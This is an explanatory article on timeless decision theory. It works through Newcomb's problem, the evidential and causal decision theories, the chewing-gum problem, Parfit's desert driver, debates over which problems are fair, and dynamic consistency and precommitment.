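# Timeless decision theory and the claim that the reasonable choice is the best policy

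## Newcomb's Problem and the two standard theories of choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. An agent who follows timeless decision theory (TDT) chooses as though setting the output of the abstract computation that makes the decision, wherever that computation runs and wherever someone predicts its result. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) offered TDT in *Timeless Decision Theory* as a way out of a dispute, then four decades old, between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Many theorists were unhappy with both theories.

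Defenders of TDT and its successors also claim, more broadly, that it is odd to call one act the reasonable choice when a different act is the best policy to have. Many philosophers do say this, most often about Newcomb's problem, the two-box puzzle that first brought EDT and CDT into conflict.

### The two boxes

Newcomb's Problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton. Nozick discussed it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which started the philosophical debate.

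A being called the Predictor, which is very good at forecasting people's choices, sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. An agent may take only the opaque box (to "one-box") or take both (to "two-box"). The Predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would one-box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would two-box. By the time the agent chooses, the Predictor has gone, and nothing can enter or leave either box. The agent knows all of this and wants as much money as possible.

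| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower figure is $1,000 larger than the upper one, so the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the Predictor did. One act *dominates* another if it turns out no worse in any possible state of the world and better in at least one. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, and it seems plain that nobody should choose a dominated act.

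Yet the rule needs a limit, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to assume that studying has no effect on whether he passes. The University of Notre Dame's lecture notes *Newcomb's problem* fix the rule by restricting it to cases where the agent's choice has no causal influence on which state obtains. If a choice could change the earlier prediction, the restricted rule would not apply and one-boxing would clearly be right. Newcomb's Problem as Nozick posed it contains no such backward influence, so the restricted rule applies and favours two-boxing.

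Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives another argument for the same answer, which goes back to Nozick. Suppose the agent has a friend who can see into the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay better. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, since taking both pays $1,000 more in either case. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed friend would advise without looking at the signal, and it would be strange to act against that advice.

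The opposing argument, for taking one box, is based on the Predictor's record. Suppose the Predictor has played this game a thousand times without an error. Everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, and everyone who took both left with a thousand. For an agent who wants money and can choose which group to join, taking one box seems an easy decision.

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which answer it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in 2020, when a survey cited in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* found that 39.0% favored taking both boxes and 31.2% favored taking one.

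### Expected utility and its two readings

EDT and CDT both say to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Take a bet on a fair coin that pays $5 on heads and costs $3 on tails. If we measure utility in dollars, the bet's expected utility is ½ × 5 + ½ × (−3) = 1. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so the agent should bet.

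The probability of heads is the same whether or not anyone bets on the coin, but the student's chance of passing depends on what he does. The general recipe must therefore use the probability of each state *if the agent performs the act*. The difference between EDT and CDT is what that "if" means.

In EDT it means ordinary conditional probability. For an act A and possible states S₁, S₂ and so on:

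EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

Here P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability the agent would give to the state Sᵢ on learning that they do A, and Σ sums the products over all the states. The best act is the one that would be the best news. An evidential reasoner holds fixed only what they already know, so every other belief, including beliefs about the past, may change when they learn which act they do.

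Robert Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, a letter he wrote in May 1972 after coming across Nozick's puzzle, proposed a different weight:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A and Sᵢ)

The expression A > Sᵢ stands for a counterfactual: if the agent were to do A, then Sᵢ would obtain. A causal reasoner holds fixed the past and everything else that the act cannot cause, and lets only the effects of the act vary. David Lewis later reached the same result in another way. He had the agent list every hypothesis K about how the things they care about do and do not depend causally on their acts, and weigh each hypothesis by its plain probability:

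EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(A and Kᵢ)

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* repeats a standard pair of sentences that shows how the two meanings of "if" differ. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is surely true, because Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" implies that a second assassin was standing ready, which most people doubt. We evaluate the first sentence by adding the news that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy to the rest of our evidence. We evaluate the second by keeping the past as it was, changing Oswald's act, and working out what would have followed.

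Stalnaker preferred the causal formula because an act can be evidence for a good state without helping to produce it. He thought that someone who performs the act for the sake of the evidence behaves like an ostrich, changing the signs while knowing that the facts stay the same. He accepted that, in Newcomb's Problem, a person who has taken both boxes should be willing to bet that the million is not there, but should still not wish to have chosen otherwise, since a different choice would have changed only the fair odds on the bet.

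### The problem with a 90% accurate Predictor

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work the problem through for a Predictor who is right nine times in ten, whichever choice the agent makes. With utility equal to dollars, the evidential values are:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

One-boxing wins by $799,000.

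For the causal calculation, let *q* be the agent's credence (degree of belief) that the opaque box is full. Neither act can affect the contents, so the same *q* goes into both lines:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*q*
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever *q* is, so an agent should take both boxes whether she is almost certain that the box is full or almost certain that it is empty. The Predictor's accuracy does not enter the calculation. Some philosophers hold that two-boxing would no longer be right if the Predictor were perfect, because the choice would then be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Causal theorists such as Howard Sobel reply that even a one-boxer who is certain of getting the million leaves behind $1,000 she could have taken.

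In the evidential calculation accuracy does matter, though very little of it is enough. If the Predictor is right with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*. The two are equal when

1,000,000*p* = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

which gives *p* = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005. At 50.05% accuracy an evidential reasoner is indifferent, and above that they one-box. A Predictor who does slightly better than a coin toss would do, because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the visible one. Nobody can dismiss the conflict, then, on the ground that near-perfect prediction of human choices is fantasy.

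Schmidtz and Wright also show how easily the way one draws the table can obscure the disagreement. If the columns are "the Predictor is right" and "the Predictor is wrong", one-boxing yields $1,000,000 or $0, and two-boxing yields $1,000 or $1,001,000. Neither row dominates, and with a 90% probability on the first column, one-boxing looks plainly better. Both tables describe the same situation correctly. The two sides disagree about whether an agent may let the probability of a full box vary with an act that has no influence on it. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew for certain that their choice had no influence, and only the opaque box if they could not rule influence out.

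### The chewing-gum problem

If Newcomb's Problem were the only case, EDT would have a good deal in its favour, since its followers leave with the money. Causal theorists answer with a case in which following the news looks foolish. Yudkowsky's version concerns chewing gum. A study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. Then a second study finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks down the death rates:

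| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene CGTA | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum lowers the death rate in both rows, since it helps to kill the bacteria that form the abscesses. Chewers die more often only because the gene makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew. (Yudkowsky gives the overall rates from the first study as 90% for chewers and 10% for the rest. These cannot be averages of the rows, because no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90% and no mixture of 99% and 11% comes to 10%. The argument does not depend on them.)

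Suppose 95% of chewers have the gene and 5% of non-chewers do. The chance of death given chewing is then 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 85%. The chance given not chewing is 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%, or about 15%. An evidential reasoner who applies these rates to their own case avoids the gum, because chewing would be strong evidence that they will die. A causal reasoner uses the same credence *g* that they have the gene for both acts. Chewing then cuts the risk by 10 percentage points if they have the gene and by 3 if they lack it, so they chew regardless of the value of *g*. This advantage has the same form as the $1,000 gained by taking both boxes.

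Most people side with the causal reasoner here. Refusing gum can't remove a gene, so a person who abstains gives up real protection just to avoid a bad sign. Critics call this "managing the news", and Arbital notes that defenders of TDT and related theories make the same criticism.

Philosophers usually call this class of case Solomon's Problem, after a version that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Kings who do so tend to lose their thrones, but the cause is a lack of charisma, which also disposes them to send for other men's wives. Nozick's 1969 article already contained a case of this kind, about a man who considers giving up an academic career because the desire for one is correlated with an inherited disease. The best-known variant uses smoking and a cancer gene. Yudkowsky avoided it because smoking actually causes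 cancer, and readers find that hard to set aside.

One defence of EDT is the "tickle defence". If the gene works by producing an urge to chew, then a person who feels the urge already has evidence of the gene, and chewing adds none. An evidential reasoner may therefore chew. The defence depends on the agent being able to notice the urge. Yudkowsky also reports that its proponents believe it leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's Problem, in which case EDT would no longer recommend one-boxing, the answer that made it attractive.

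Without the tickle defence, an evidential reasoner takes one box and avoids the gum, while a causal reasoner takes both boxes and chews. Gibbard and Harper said that the two problems have the same structure, since in each the less rewarding act is a sign of a good state that it does not produce. If they are right, anyone who wants to one-box and also to chew gum is being inconsistent. Most of the later literature therefore treated Newcomb's Problem as a contest between EDT and CDT.

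Nozick, who favoured two-boxing, had been more careful. He asked those who disagreed to say what difference between the cases makes it right to follow dominance in one but not the other, and he warned against concluding that there is no such difference just because nobody had found one. In 1993 he suggested a compromise in which an agent takes a weighted mix of evidential and causal value. On the figures above, the evidential gain from one-boxing is $799,000 and the causal loss is $1,000, so an agent who gives evidential value more than 0.125% of the weight will one-box. An agent with a small evidential weight could one-box and still chew gum, where the evidential stakes are smaller relative to the causal ones. Yudkowsky thinks, from his own limited experience, that this combination of answers is common among people new to the subject. He takes this as a hint that they are following some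 coherent principle that is neither EDT nor CDT.

### The reasonable act and the profitable disposition

Causal theorists have to explain why people who follow their theory end up with a thousand dollars. They usually reply that the Predictor rewards irrationality, and that rewarding irrational behaviour does not make it rational. But many also concede that, given enough time beforehand, the rational thing to do is to become a one-boxer, a view the Notre Dame notes attribute to the two-boxer.

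CDT supports the concession. Before the Predictor has examined the agent, the agent's character is one of the causes of the prediction, so becoming a reliable one-boxer at that stage causally raises the chance of a full box. With the 90% accurate Predictor, it is worth $900,000, against $101,000 for remaining a two-boxer. These causal values match the evidential ones. Once the Predictor has left, the causal value of one-boxing is $1,000 less than that of two-boxing.

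The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts, on behalf of CDT, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box. On this view, someone who takes both boxes may have prepared badly, but the act is rational given the circumstances, which include the bad preparation. Someone who prepared well will act irrationally by one-boxing and become a millionaire.

The two judgements do not formally contradict each other, because one concerns a disposition and the other an act, and a causal theorist can say that the disposition and the act have different effects. Defenders of TDT think the two should not be judged separately. They hold that a theory of rational choice should not imply that people ought to become the sort of person who does not follow it.

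## Problems that pay only for what an agent decides

Gibbard and Harper (1978) gave the causal theorists' reply in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They drew the moral that if a being predicts behaviour very well and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

David Lewis made the reply more sharply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, there were no millions to be had, and they could decide only whether to take the thousand. He preferred to say that the Predictor "pre-rewards" one-boxers, since the act does not cause the reward.

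Lewis also asked whether one-boxers have to accept this moral and concluded, with regret, that they do not. Suppose the Predictor announces that he will now leave a million if and only if he predicts the choice that EDT condemns, whichever that is. Let *m*₁ be the agent's credence that the million is there given that she takes one box, and *m*₂ her credence given that she takes both. The visible thousand is a thousandth of a million, so EDT condemns one-boxing when *m*₁ < *m*₂ + 0.001.

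- If EDT condemns one-boxing, the Predictor pays one-boxers. Then *m*₁ is close to 1 and *m*₂ close to 0, so EDT recommends one-boxing.
- If EDT condemns two-boxing, the Predictor pays two-boxers. Then *m*₂ is close to 1 and *m*₁ close to 0, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
- If the two choices tie, he pays nobody. Then *m*₁ and *m*₂ are both close to 0, and two-boxing wins by the visible thousand, so they do not tie.

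Nobody can set this problem, because each case contradicts itself. Announcing a reward for an act makes the act rational by EDT's standard, so a predictor can enrich people for being irrational by that standard only if they don't expect the reward. Lewis called the result a standoff, since causal theorists can consistently hold that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing while one-boxers go on thinking, just as consistently, that it proves a good deal.

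Those who say the Predictor rewards irrationality are therefore assuming CDT's account of irrationality. Yudkowsky answers by describing what the Predictor responds to without first deciding which choice is rational.

### What the payoffs depend on

Some problems really are rigged. Yudkowsky imagines a Predictor who hates the followers of some decision theory Q. At 7 a.m. he examines an agent and leaves the opaque box empty if she follows Q, but fills it if she doesn't. Her choice makes no difference to what he puts in the box, so everyone takes both boxes. Followers of Q end up with less money than everyone else, but nobody would hold that against Q. Arbital has a cruder example, a being called Omicron who hits followers of CDT with a sledgehammer whatever they choose.

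In the Alphabetical Box problem, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses by the rule "take whichever option comes first in the alphabet". Taking box A to save the daughter does not work, because the superintelligence reads the agent's thoughts and will see that the agent weighed consequences instead of following the rule. In a milder version, an opaque box A holds a million dollars if and only if the Predictor believes the agent will choose alphabetically. People who alphabetize do better here than people who weigh consequences, but Yudkowsky does not think this makes alphabetizing more rational. The outcome depends on the agent's method of choosing, so two agents who take the same box for different reasons get different results.

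Newcomb's Problem is different, as Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. The Predictor fills the box for any agent who will take only that box. She gets the million dollars whether she reaches that choice through EDT, through a theory nobody has yet written down, or by picking the option that comes last alphabetically.

Yudkowsky calls a problem *algorithm-invariant* if agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, whichever algorithm they use. Otherwise, the problem is algorithm-dependent. Philosophers assume invariance whenever they draw a payoff table, since they label its rows with choices rather than decision theories.

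A record of past results cannot establish that a problem is fair in this way. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people of one genotype ill for a month and people of the other ill for only a day. By coincidence, only people of the first genotype have ever taken B, so everyone who took A was ill for a week and everyone who took B was ill for a month. The outcome appears to depend only on the choice of vaccine, though it also depends on genotype. Someone who knows all this, and knows that she has the second genotype, would be foolish to choose A. Yudkowsky therefore bases his definitions on a problem's mechanism, meaning the full procedure that determines what each agent gets.

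A problem is *decision-determined* if no step of its mechanism depends on any property of the agent except her decision-type. Her decision-type is the choice she makes, being the agent she is, in a given situation that she actually faces at some point in the problem. Newcomb's Problem uses the decision-type twice. At 7 a.m. the Predictor fills the box if the agent is of the one-boxing type, and at 8 a.m. her type determines which boxes she takes. The mechanism can also involve chance. If the Predictor fills the box with 90% probability if the agent is a one-boxer, two one-boxers may receive different sums even though they had the same odds.

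A problem is *action-determined* if its mechanism refers to nothing about the agent except acts she has already performed. Newcomb's Problem fails this test because the Predictor responds to the agent's choice before she makes it. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because we can always rewrite "the act she performed" as "the kind of choice she makes in that situation", but not every decision-determined problem is action-determined.

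Nozick's original version fails even the weaker test. He specified in a footnote that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the person will consciously randomize, for example by flipping a coin. So someone who takes one box because a coin landed heads does worse than someone who takes one box after reflection. Yudkowsky avoids this by assuming that the agent has no coin, or that the Predictor can forecast the flip.

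| Problem | What the payoff depends on | Class |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bet on a coin | Whether the agent bets, and the coin | Action-determined, and so also decision-determined |
| Newcomb's Problem, with a Predictor who can forecast coin flips | The agent's decision-type | Decision-determined but not action-determined |
| Newcomb's Problem with Nozick's footnote | The decision-type, and whether the agent randomizes | Algorithm-dependent |
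| The Alphabetical Box | The agent's method of choosing | Algorithm-dependent |
| The chewing-gum problem | Whether the agent chews, and her genes | Not decision-determined |

The last row explains why the survival of people who avoid gum does not count against CDT. A chewer with the gene can expect to do worse than an abstainer without it, but she would do worse whatever she chose. On Yudkowsky's account, the one-boxers' wealth does count against CDT, because the mechanism treats all agents alike apart from their choice.

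### An agent who takes the best decision-type

Yudkowsky next constructs an agent, Gloria, and shows in four steps that no other agent can expect to do better on decision-determined problems that Gloria fully understands.

1. The mechanism refers to nothing about an agent except her decision-type *d*. Each type therefore comes with a fixed set of chances, the same for every agent of that type.
2. Given Gloria's utilities, each type has an expected value: V(*d*) = Σ P(*oᵢ*; *d*) × U(*oᵢ*), where P(*oᵢ*; *d*) is the chance that the mechanism gives outcome *oᵢ* to an agent of type *d*.
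3. Gloria knows the mechanism, so she can work out V for every type. She finds a type *d*\* that no other type beats and makes the choice that belongs to it. Since she reliably chooses in this way, *d*\* is her type, and it was already her type when the Predictor examined her.
4. Any rival has some type too, and its value is at most V(*d*\*).

With the 90% accurate Predictor, the one-boxing type averages $900,000 and the two-boxing type $101,000, so Gloria takes one box. No agent beats her on average, although a two-boxer may on a single occasion, since one in ten finds the box full and leaves with $1,001,000.

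The proof is short because most of it follows from the definition. If payoffs depend on an agent's decision-type, the best an agent can do is to have the best type. At this stage Yudkowsky claims only that an agent like Gloria is possible and that no other agent outperforms her in this class of problems, not that she is rational. A causal theorist can accept all four steps and still object that Gloria leaves a thousand dollars behind when she is standing in front of a full box.

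Gloria doesn't need to believe that her action can fill the box in order to take only that box. In Yudkowsky's example, a causal reasoner called Randy wrongly assumes that she believes this, because he would take only one box himself only if he believed it. But Gloria could be a short computer program that receives a description of the problem, tabulates V and prints the best choice. Such a program need not contain any belief about backward causation.

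CDT has the same standing on action-determined problems, where the agent affects her payoff only through the effects of her act. The causal expected value of an act is then the average payoff to agents who perform it. An agent who picks the act with the highest value picks what Gloria would pick, so no agent or algorithm can outperform her.

In Newcomb's Problem, the values CDT assigns to the two acts cannot both match the average payoffs of the agents who choose them. CDT values both acts with the same credence *q* that the box is full, but *q* would have to be 0.9 to match the one-boxers' average and 0.1 to match the two-boxers'.

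Yudkowsky attributes both successes to a property he calls *determinative symmetry*. Suppose Randy must press one of two buttons. The brown one pays $1,000 and the orange one pays $10,000, so he presses orange. Now suppose pressing orange also cancels a deposit of $1,000,000 due on Wednesday. If Randy knows this and takes it into account, he presses brown and ends up with $1,001,000. If he knows it but leaves it out of his deliberation, he presses orange and ends up with $991,000 less. His decision then lacks determinative symmetry, because the lost deposit affects what he gets but not what he chooses.

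An agent has determinative symmetry when everything she believes her decision determines also helps to determine her decision. A causal reasoner has it in an action-determined problem because she considers every known effect of her act. She lacks it in Newcomb's Problem, where the kind of choice she makes, given who she is, determines what is in the box. She knows this but does not let it influence her choice, whereas Gloria lets it influence hers.

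A causal theorist can reply that Randy ignores something he could have prevented, since the lost deposit is an effect of pressing the orange button, whereas the empty box is not an effect of taking both boxes. Whether someone who takes both boxes makes the same mistake as Randy depends on whether a deliberating agent settles only her act or also her decision-type. Appealing to determinative symmetry restates that disagreement without resolving it.

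### The driver in the desert

One objection is that decision-determined problems may be too strange to matter, even if Gloria does best on them. On this view, the purpose of deciding is to bring about good effects by acting. A being who pays people for what they are going to decide gives the mental process of deciding an extra effect it was never meant to have. If he paid people for believing that the sky is green, nobody would change the theory of belief in response.

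Yudkowsky replies with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A motorist breaks down in the desert at midnight, and only one other driver is near. The motorist promises a large reward if the driver will take him home. He has no money with him, and a blush or his tone of voice always gives away his lies. He also never does anything that would leave him worse off. Once he is home, paying would leave him worse off, so he knows he will break the promise. The driver can see this and leaves him in the desert.

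In Yudkowsky's version the reward is $100, and the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol. A driver who cares only about money gains $80 by rescuing a motorist who will pay and loses $20 by rescuing one who will not, so he will stop if he thinks the chance of payment is above one in five. His decision depends on whether he expects the motorist to pay, not on the motorist's theory of rationality or any wish to reward foolishness.

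A causal reasoner who has reached town would refuse to pay, because paying costs $100 and brings him nothing. EDT leads to the same choice. According to Arbital, an evidential reasoner who is already in town knows that she is there, so if she refused to pay, she would conclude that the driver had misread her face, not that she was still in the desert. A driver who is a good judge of character would foresee both refusals, leave both reasoners in the desert, and take home only people who would pay once they arrived.

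Real drivers are not perfect judges of whether a motorist will pay. A motorist may blush for unrelated reasons, or sincerely believe he will pay and then not do it. Yudkowsky accepts that the everyday case is not strictly decision-determined, and that Gloria, as he defined her, has no answer to it unless the driver is an ideal predictor. He calls such cases "decision-contaminated", meaning that the motorist's decision-type affects the outcome but so do other facts about him.

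He argues that CDT computes the wrong expected utilities if other people's treatment of us depends on our dispositions at all, even by as little as 0.0001. CDT can still recommend the right act. If a Newcomb Predictor is right 50.01% of the time, one-boxers average $500,100 and two-boxers $500,900, so it is still better to be a two-boxer. But the advantage is $800, and CDT calculates it as $1,000. This error changes the choice when the visible prize is below $200, and it changes the answer slightly whenever the agent must decide how much to do or spend.

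In the desert case, being the paying type can be better even if the driver can barely tell from the motorist's face whether he will pay. If the motorist values his life at $1,000,000, as in Arbital's version, and being the paying type raises his chance of rescue by 0.0001, that increase is worth $100. The expected cost of being the paying type is $100 multiplied by the chance of rescue, which is less than $100 unless rescue is certain, so the paying type does slightly better.

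Yudkowsky thinks an agent should take such influences into account however small they are, because doing so has no disadvantage. In a problem without them, Gloria and a causal reasoner make the same choice.

### The reply from reputation

Causal theorists can answer that people mostly predict one another from past behaviour. If the driver looks up the motorist's record of keeping promises, paying today causes other people to trust him tomorrow, so CDT can recommend paying. CDT can also recommend taking one box in a series of Newcomb problems if the Predictor judges by earlier rounds. An agent who takes one box in round 1 gives up $1,000, but CDT endorses this as an investment if it raises the chance of a full box in round 2 by more than 0.001.

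Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning where it applies, but he thinks it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Suppose the Predictor is right 90% of the time whatever the agent did before, and someone takes one box five times in a row and then takes both. The chance that the sixth box is empty is 90%, the same as for someone who has always taken both. Given her present choice, her earlier ones make no difference to that chance. A causal reasoner then has no reason to build a reputation, because this Predictor does not use it.

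Even if the Predictor considers past rounds, one-boxing to build a good record may not help a causal reasoner if everyone knows when the series ends. In the last of five rounds, she has no future round to influence, so she will take both boxes. The Predictor can work this out and leaves the fifth box empty. One-boxing in the fourth round then gains her nothing, so she takes both boxes there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The argument works with any known upper limit on the number of rounds, however large. Yudkowsky notes that it also requires a Predictor who anticipates the agent's reasoning as well as reading her record. If other people respond strictly to past acts, the problem is action-determined, and the causal reasoner cannot lose.

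A causal theorist may also say that a driver who reads faces is responding to something physical, and that an ideal agent would control her face. Arbital replies that people do not have such control, and Yudkowsky adds that a sensible driver would give little weight to the face of someone who had it. Real people are neither fully transparent nor fully opaque, so how far CDT goes wrong in ordinary life depends on how well others can guess our choices after taking our record into account, which is an empirical question.

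### Is the class drawn to suit the theory?

Yudkowsky says that CDT fits action-determined problems as a key fits a lock. One could say the same of Gloria and decision-determined problems, and a critic may suspect that each side calls problems fair simply because it wins them.

Even someone who doesn't side with Gloria can grant that her class contains every action-determined problem, so she loses nothing on those and gains on others. Accounts differ, however, on where the class ends. Yudkowsky allows a mechanism to refer only to decisions that the agent does face. Read strictly, this excludes Parfit's case even if the driver predicts perfectly, since a motorist left in the desert never has to decide whether to pay. The class is wider in Arbital's account of functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of TDT, where a fair problem may depend on how the agent would behave in any situation,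 but on nothing else about her algorithm.

Arbital also concedes that the wider class does not quite include every problem that a causal theorist would call fair. Suppose a $20 bill is lying in the street. Two days ago a powerful being bombed an orphanage if, and only if, the algorithm of logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes TDT and FDT, outputs "pick up the bill". The being has no such rule about CDT. A causal reasoner picks up the money. She also believes that an LDT agent would be $20 better off for doing the same, since nobody can now change what happened two days ago. She therefore considers the problem fair, but it is unfair by LDT's standard, because the being has singled out one algorithm for punishment, and an LDT agent who cares about the orphanage leaves the bill where it is.

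By Yudkowsky's definitions, this case falls outside both classes because its mechanism mentions a particular algorithm. But a causal theorist who judges fairness by what follows from the act has no reason to consider that part of the mechanism. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether a problem is fair because of their original dispute about what depends on the agent's choice.

Causal theorists have a rival standard, which Wells (2019) sets out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. It separates doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. One-boxers usually face a full box, while two-boxers usually face an empty one. Among people whose boxes have the same contents, two-boxers always end up $1,000 ahead of one-boxers. On this view, one-boxers are richer because they had better opportunities, not because they chose better. Wells also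 describes a new problem in which, he argues, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT with the same opportunities. A reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that he has described such a problem.

*Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges the defence of two-boxing that says two-boxers never had an opportunity to make more. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something for her own reasons, but a hidden device would have made her do it if she had wavered. Many philosophers say that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. According to the paper, anyone who says this cannot also use the opportunity defence. Causal theorists who reject the usual reading of Frankfurt cases can still use it.

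In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) states the dispute without the word "fair" by comparing decision theory to testing a drug. An experimenter varies one thing, holds fixed whatever it does not influence, and looks at the results. If we vary the *act* in Newcomb's Problem, we must hold the contents of the box fixed, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's *decision theory*, the experiment has to start when she could adopt the theory, before the Predictor examines her. The contents of the box are then among the results, and theories that recommend one-boxing do far better. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks that the real disagreement is about what to vary and that arguments over the formula for expected utility are a distraction.

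The same method gives the accepted answer, which is to smoke, when a gene or lesion causes the harm. Neither what a person does nor which theory they follow changes whether they have the lesion, so someone who gives up smoking because of it loses the pleasure and gains no protection. Greene also requires that the reward not depend on which theory the agent follows, a condition close to Yudkowsky's algorithm-invariance. We learn nothing about CDT from a demon who kills its followers, just as we learn nothing about a drug from a trial in which someone poisons the patients who take it.

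By this standard, Greene rejects the claim that the Predictor rewards people *for* irrationality, since it rewards them for being predicted to one-box. Causal theorists may add that one-boxing is irrational, and Greene thinks that is all Gibbard, Harper and Lewis meant. But those who judge rationality by the effects of acts should then accept that rational agents end up worse off, without calling the Predictor biased against them.

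Greene prefers to test theories because he finds it odd that rationality should be a hindrance once we have set aside differences in ability, belief and luck. Causal theorists need not share that judgement. He also suspects that no decision theory does best in every suitable problem. His test cannot assess an agent's theory if the Predictor made his forecast before she was born, because no theory she adopts can have influenced it. Greene says that the experiment then measures the success of whatever produced her. Gloria still takes one box in this case, because her table of decision-types and payoffs doesn't include when the forecast was made.

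## Agents that wish they decided differently

A causal reasoner wants to be a one-boxer before the Predictor examines her, but takes both boxes once he has gone. She learns nothing in between that explains the change, since she knew all along that he would make his forecast and leave. Gloria, who picks the decision-type with the best average payoff, favors one-boxing at both times.

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if she makes the choice in each situation that she would have wanted to commit to in advance. The standard example of dynamic inconsistency is the 1953 Allais Paradox. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. But the second pair of gambles is equivalent to a 34% chance of facing the first pair.

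Yudkowsky shows how someone could make money from a person with both preferences. At noon a trader rolls a hundred-sided die and ends the game if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05, he looks at a switch. If it is set to Y, he pays the player $2,400. If it is set to X, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $2,500 unless it shows 34. The switch starts at Y. Before noon the player faces the second pair of gambles, so she pays a penny to move the switch to X. If the game continues after the first roll, she faces the first pair and pays a second penny to move the switch back to Y, where it started.

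An agent is reflectively inconsistent if, by her present standards, she wishes she ran a different decision algorithm, even if she can't change the one she has. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because she wants her future self to run an algorithm that chooses differently. But an agent can be reflectively inconsistent even if what she wants does not change over time. In the Alphabetical Box problem, for example, a parent who weighs consequences has stable wants but would gladly rewrite herself to choose alphabetically.

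### Paying to be bound

Suppose a causal reasoner learns on Monday that the Predictor will examine her on Tuesday and that she will face the boxes on Wednesday. For $100 she can hire a gunman who will shoot her if she takes both boxes. If the Predictor is 90% accurate, then by her causal calculation the threat raises her expected winnings from $101,000 to $900,000, so she pays. On Wednesday, with the Predictor gone, the gunman offers to leave for another $100. Taking both boxes will now gain her $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, so she pays again, for a net gain of $900.

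Whether she loses by this depends on what the Predictor expected. If he did not expect the gunman to accept a second payment, he has filled the box, and she leaves with $1,000,800 after both fees. If he did expect it, the box is empty and she leaves with $800. A causal reasoner who anticipates this will look for a gunman who would refuse a second payment, and she will pay more for him.

In the chewing-gum problem, by contrast, a causal reasoner has no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, because doing so would not remove the gene. Yudkowsky offers this difference as a first answer to Nozick's question about what separates the two cases, and as evidence against Gibbard and Harper's view that the cases have the same structure.

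In 1985, the philosopher Edward McClennen distinguished two ways of dealing with a future self who will want something different. A *sophisticated chooser* predicts what she will want later and makes sure now that she cannot act on it. Ulysses does this when he has himself tied to the mast before his ship reaches the Sirens. A *resolute chooser* makes a plan and carries it out without such restraints. McClennen argued that it is better to be resolute, since restraining oneself in advance usually takes resources.

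He also described a game in which two players, Row and Column, could both gain from such a commitment. Column moves second, and each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays bottom | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by playing right, whatever Row has done. Row can see this and plays bottom, so each of them gets 2, although both would prefer the top-left cell. Suppose Column can pay 0.2 for a device that prevents him from playing right. Row then plays top, and Column gets 2.8. If Row could see that Column was resolved to play left, Column would get 3 without paying for the device. McClennen blamed Column's way of choosing for the bad result, because Row would willingly play top if Column were going to play left.

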